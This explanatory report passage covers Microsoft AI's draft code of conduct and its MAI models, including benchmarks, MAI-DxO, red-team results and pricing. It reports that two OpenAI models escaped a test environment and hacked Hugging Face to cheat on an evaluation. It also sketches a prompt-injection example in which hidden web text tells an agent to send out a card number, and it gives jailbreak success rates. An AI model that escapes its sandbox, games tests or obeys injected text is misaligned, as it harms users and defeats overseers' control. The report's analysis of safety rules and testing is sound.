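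Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on an MAI model and forbids it to spend more than £500 without approval. If a customer tells it to buy an £800 ticket immediately, the company's policy takes priority. If a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the agent to send the customer's card number elsewhere, the agent should ignore it. If the company tells the agent to break into a competitor's booking system, the agent should refuse, because neither operators nor users can override the code.

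That last request would cross one of the code's red lines. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, making malicious deepfakes, and using deception or collusion to evade human oversight. The cyberattack ban covers exploit code, which takes advantage of a security flaw. Defenders also write exploit code to test their own systems, and the Superintelligence team has built a cybersecurity model, so the ban's effect will depend largely on how Microsoft applies it to legitimate testing. Gibson's short summary does not mention an exception for such testing.

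Several rules deal with autonomy:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown by authorised people.
- Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs new permission to continue past it.
- A model should use no more system access than it needs, and must flag operations with lasting effects before it runs them.
- It must not expand its own goals, or hide its actions from human auditors.
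- Any sub-agent to which it delegates work must follow safety limits at least as strict, and must also obey shutdown instructions.

Under Microsoft's draft code, a model that can finish a task only by meaningfully violating the code is supposed to fail the task. This rule would apply to a case like the one in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not mention this case, though Microsoft cited recent hacking campaigns involving AI agents as a reason not to delay.

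These rules make the essay's promise of limited autonomy much more concrete, but they clarify its promise of domain-specific systems less. Gibson reports that the code puts predictable safety and control ahead of "all-purpose superintelligence", but the detailed rules limit what a model may do in a given task, and would apply equally well to a general-purpose model.

The code applies only to MAI models. Hennis found that its glossary excludes other models that Microsoft uses or hosts. Copilot still relies on OpenAI's technology, so two features of the same product could follow different rules depending on which company's model runs them. Operators take responsibility for using the models appropriately, but the code does not change anyone's duties under the law or existing contracts.

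The draft code was not yet in force when Microsoft published it, and Microsoft was not using it to train models. The company planned to revise it towards the end of 2026, after six weeks of consultation, and to use the revised version to guide model development from 2027. Microsoft calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models behave today, and does not intend it to replace the company's safety, legal or governance processes.

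Enforcement will therefore depend mainly on how Microsoft trains and tests its models. Hennis advises companies to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, not as a control they can rely on. Some of the code's rules are specific enough for outsiders to test. For example, an operator could set a stopping condition and see whether the model continues past it. A rule against hiding information is much harder to check, because a successful violation would leave little evidence.

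Microsoft has a separate process for dangerous capabilities. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), the company assesses its most advanced models and rates the risk from each such capability as low, medium, high or critical. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs. Suleyman's essay has no rule for slowing down, and this process comes closer to one than the code does, although Microsoft makes the assessment itself.

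## What models has Microsoft AI built, and do they fit the stated mission?

Microsoft AI released its first two models on 28 August 2025, ten weeks before it announced the superintelligence team. The old contract, with its reported cap on training, still applied at the time. MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech. MAI-1-preview is a general language model, the first that Microsoft AI trained from start to finish.

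### The models of August 2025

MAI-1-preview is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which contains many smaller networks called experts. It sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have a very large number of parameters without using them all for every token. According to Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission*, the company trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips to follow instructions and answer everyday questions, and planned to try it in some of Copilot's text features within weeks.

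Microsoft AI also opened the model to public testing on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The press reported on release day that it ranked 13th for text, behind models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others.

The number of chips does not show how much training compute the model received. Suppose each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak rate. The cluster would then have managed:

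15,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 operations a day

At that rate, a 30-day run would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and a 100-day run about 5.2 × 10^25. Microsoft AI did not publish the length of the run, so the total is unknown.

MAI-Voice-1 can generate a minute of audio in under a second on a single chip. Microsoft AI was already using it in Copilot's Daily and Podcasts features, and described voice as the future interface for AI companions. Microsoft AI also expected to gain a lot from "orchestrating a range of specialized models", an approach it had already tried in medicine.

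### MAI-DxO and the Mayo Clinic project

MAI-DxO, the medical orchestrator in Suleyman's November 2025 essay, has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading theory. A fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO used OpenAI's o3 in its best-known results.

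Microsoft's researchers published their test in June 2025. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. MAI-DxO began with a short description of the patient and had to request everything else from a language model that held the full case and released only the findings requested. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers added up the estimated prices of the medical tests requested. At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO was right 85.5% of the time, while 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged about 20%.

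The doctors worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, and they were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how the system would compare with an ordinary hospital team. Every patient in the test had a serious and usually rare condition, so the results do not show how often MAI-DxO would order needless tests for people with minor complaints. When a requested test was missing from the published case, the language model with access to the case made up a plausible result.

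On its own, o3 reached about 79% accuracy at an estimated $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO orchestrating it, o3 reached 80% for about $2,400, or 85.5% for about $7,200. Most of the diagnostic ability thus came from OpenAI's model, and Microsoft's main contribution was to reach similar accuracy with far less testing.

Suleyman (2026) announced in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that Microsoft would develop a medical model with Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, using Mayo's clinical expertise and de-identified patient data. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals. After validation, the model will be available to other organisations through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. This project fits the essay better than anything else Microsoft AI has announced, because the model is limited to one field and doctors will supervise it. The June announcement gave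 no test results or completion date.

### MAI-Thinking-1

In April 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text, and MAI-Image-2, which generates images. In June, it announced seven more models at Build, its developer conference. Six are specialized: two make images, two generate speech, one transcribes speech, and one, MAI-Code-1-Flash, writes software. The seventh, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning model trained to use chains of thought.

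The Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), an unusually detailed technical report, describes a model with about 1 trillion parameters. The model uses 35 billion of these for each token, because each expert layer uses 8 of its 512 experts at a time. The team trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, academic papers and news, then on another 3.55 trillion with more science, mathematics and programming. It used no text written by language models in the main training, and it did not train on the outputs of other companies' models (known as distillation). The team did take one small part from OpenAI, the published tokeniser that splits text into tokens, because it worked with Microsoft's existing tools.

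These figures, unlike those for MAI-1-preview, are enough to estimate training compute. The rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, gives about 7 × 10^24 operations for the base model (6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion). The 15,000 chips in the earlier example would need about two weeks to do this. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the team rewarded the model for good answers and working code.

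The report compares the finished model with others available in the first half of 2026. The other models' scores come from their developers, who may have used different test conditions.

| Test (% correct) | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | 93.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 82.4 |
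| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 73.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 46.4 |

The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* relayed Microsoft's claim that the model matched Opus 4.6 in coding. It did on SWE-Bench Pro, but it trailed by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 on Terminal-Bench. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, and the table supports this.

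Microsoft also paid people to compare answers to 1,276 English prompts, some from Copilot's logs. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and lost 45%. It won 43% against Opus 4.6 and lost 52%. Raters liked MAI-Thinking-1's conciseness and tone but found it no more accurate than Sonnet.

MAI-Thinking-1 was still the reasoning model on Microsoft AI's website in November 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. No independent ranking compares MAI-Thinking-1 with them, but it trailed GPT-5.4 by 29 points on Terminal-Bench and was almost certainly well behind GPT-5.4's successors. Microsoft has done better with images. Suleyman wrote in June that MAI-Image-2.5 had overtaken Google's Nano Banana Pro in Arena's public voting.

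### What the safety tests covered

The technical report also describes the model's safety testing. During development, Microsoft AI's red-teamers, people who try to make a model break its rules, ran more than 2,170 scenarios of 5 to 10 conversational turns each. A separate Microsoft team and outside contractors found further weaknesses, such as harmful answers in Yoruba, Khmer and several other languages to requests the model refused in English. Microsoft AI added training data for these cases, which closed a "significant portion" of the gap.

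On about 9,500 prompts designed to get around MAI-Thinking-1's rules, simple attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time. Attacks that adapted to its replies succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for GPT-5.4. The rivals' results included their providers' safety filters, so MAI-Thinking-1 did well to come close to them.

The tests left out two areas that matter for the humanist mission. The internal red-teamers did not test agentic tool use, in which a model acts on files, programs or websites, although Microsoft had trained MAI-Thinking-1 to repair software with tools. The independent testing did not include structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model gives someone real help towards building a weapon. The technical report does not make clear whether the model was advanced enough to need the assessment in Microsoft's governance framework.

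### A larger base model

Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2, its next base model, on 15 October. A base model has not yet had post-training. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active at a time, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Microsoft trained it for 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the run took about 5.3 × 10^25 operations, between seven and eight times the estimate for MAI-Thinking-1's base model.

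Suleyman told staff that day that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing to train. His comparison relied on private technical information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders could not check it.

Five weeks later, Suleyman publicly reported a "log-perplexity" of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories report how well their models predict text and agree on limits to that score until safety monitoring catches up. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, 0.819 corresponds to a typical probability of 44% (e^−0.819). GPT-4's score of about 0.91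 corresponds to 40%, and OpenAI's newest models, which score below 0.8, exceed about 45%.

Suleyman described his model as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base. This claim is weaker than the one he had made to staff, but more believable because it is based on a shared test. MAI-Base-2 appears to have brought Microsoft's pre-training close to where OpenAI's was a few months earlier. Whether Microsoft can turn it into an equally good product depends on later training.

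### The November models and their prices

Microsoft released seven more models on 17 November 2026, at its Ignite conference. Gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists models for coding, cybersecurity, images, real-time processing and decision-making. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promoted them mostly on price. It claimed that the coding model, MAI Code 2, offers 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Opus 5.5's quality at 5% of the price.

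MAI Code 2's price advantage is smaller without its promotional discount. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) gives the average cost per task as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. But TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) notes that Microsoft used a promotional price, 50% below normal. At full price, a task would cost about $0.62, which is 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cost and 10% of Opus 5.5's.

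Microsoft also used the discounted price when it put the cost of the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash at 65% of GPT-6 Luna's. At full price, MAI Code 2 Flash would cost about 30% more than Luna. It may still be worth the money, since it averaged 61.0% on three coding tests, compared with Luna's 55.1%.

All these scores are Microsoft's own, and TrustList found no independent test of either coding model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also became generally available in GitHub Copilot on the day of the launch, as らぼまる's *MAI Code 2、FlashがGitHub Copilotに登場* (2026) shows.

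The cybersecurity models look for flaws in software. Microsoft followed the first, MAI Cyber 1 Flash, with a cheaper model that it ran inside a system called MDASH. Microsoft AI said the latest, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test called CyberGymE2E, at less than 2% of the cost per task.

### Are the models domain-specific?

Most of Microsoft AI's models are specialised, but many specialise in a medium such as speech or images, whereas Suleyman's essay was about specialising in fields such as medicine. Transcription and image models would be narrow whatever Microsoft's philosophy, so they do little to test his argument about control.

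The coding and cybersecurity models are better examples, although the coding models are fairly broad. GitHub (2026) calls MAI Code 2 a "general purpose coding model". TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026) reports that Microsoft also adapted MAI Code 2 Flash into MAI Work Flash, which serves Microsoft 365. If a coding model can become an office model with some further work, its original training cannot have confined it very tightly to code.

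Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by training three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combining them into a single general model. MAI-Base-2 is a larger general-purpose foundation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* argues that medicine and software engineering "demand more than a general-purpose model", and describes adapting models with experts in each field. Such adaptation can make a model better at its job, but it doesn't necessarily remove the abilities the model already had.

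Frontier tuning also complicates safety testing, as does the option Suleyman announced in June for developers to tune the weights themselves. A tuned model may behave differently from the one Microsoft tested, which is a milder form of the problem the essay describes with systems that keep changing.

### Limits on autonomy

When he launched the Build models, Suleyman wrote that such systems "must remain tools" under human control. The most detailed rules for that control are in the draft code of conduct, which is not yet in force. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a revised company standard that matches safeguards to a system's agentic capabilities and adds more where the risk is higher. The standard covers applications as well as models, so products may have some limits that are not in a model's documentation.

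The products are becoming more autonomous. GitHub described the new coding models as a move from lightweight assistance to "complex, agentic software engineering". Microsoft AI advertised the Ignite models as cheap enough to "run agents 24-7". At Build, Microsoft had also introduced Scout, an agent that stays on in the background and handles office tasks such as scheduling. TrustList reports that Microsoft has not yet tuned MAI Code 2 for very long agentic tasks, but the word "yet" suggests that it plans to.

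An agent can work all day and still be under control if people can see what it does and stop it. Microsoft would need to show that people can do this by testing agents as they work, which the internal red-teaming of MAI-Thinking-1 left out.

### Whose models run Copilot?

Copilot is a family of products that use different models. In GitHub Copilot, users choose from models that include OpenAI's and Microsoft's own. MAI Code 2 is available only on paid plans, while MAI Code 2 Flash is available on both free and paid plans.

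Elsewhere, Microsoft often decides which model handles a request. In June 2026, The AI Economy still described Copilot as running on OpenAI's GPT models. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft had begun using MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features. In October, 凤凰网 still listed Copilot among products that used OpenAI's models. Microsoft added MAI Work Flash to Microsoft 365 in November. None of these accounts gives the share of requests each company's models handle.

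Microsoft seems to be replacing its partners first on frequent, well-defined tasks, where a small model is good enough and the savings add up. In June, Suleyman gave the example of an MAI model tuned for Excel, which he said matched GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. Microsoft has less reason to hurry on harder work, since its licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032. In August 2025, Microsoft AI said it would keep using the best models from its own team, its partners and the open-source community. A year later, Farhadi told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission.
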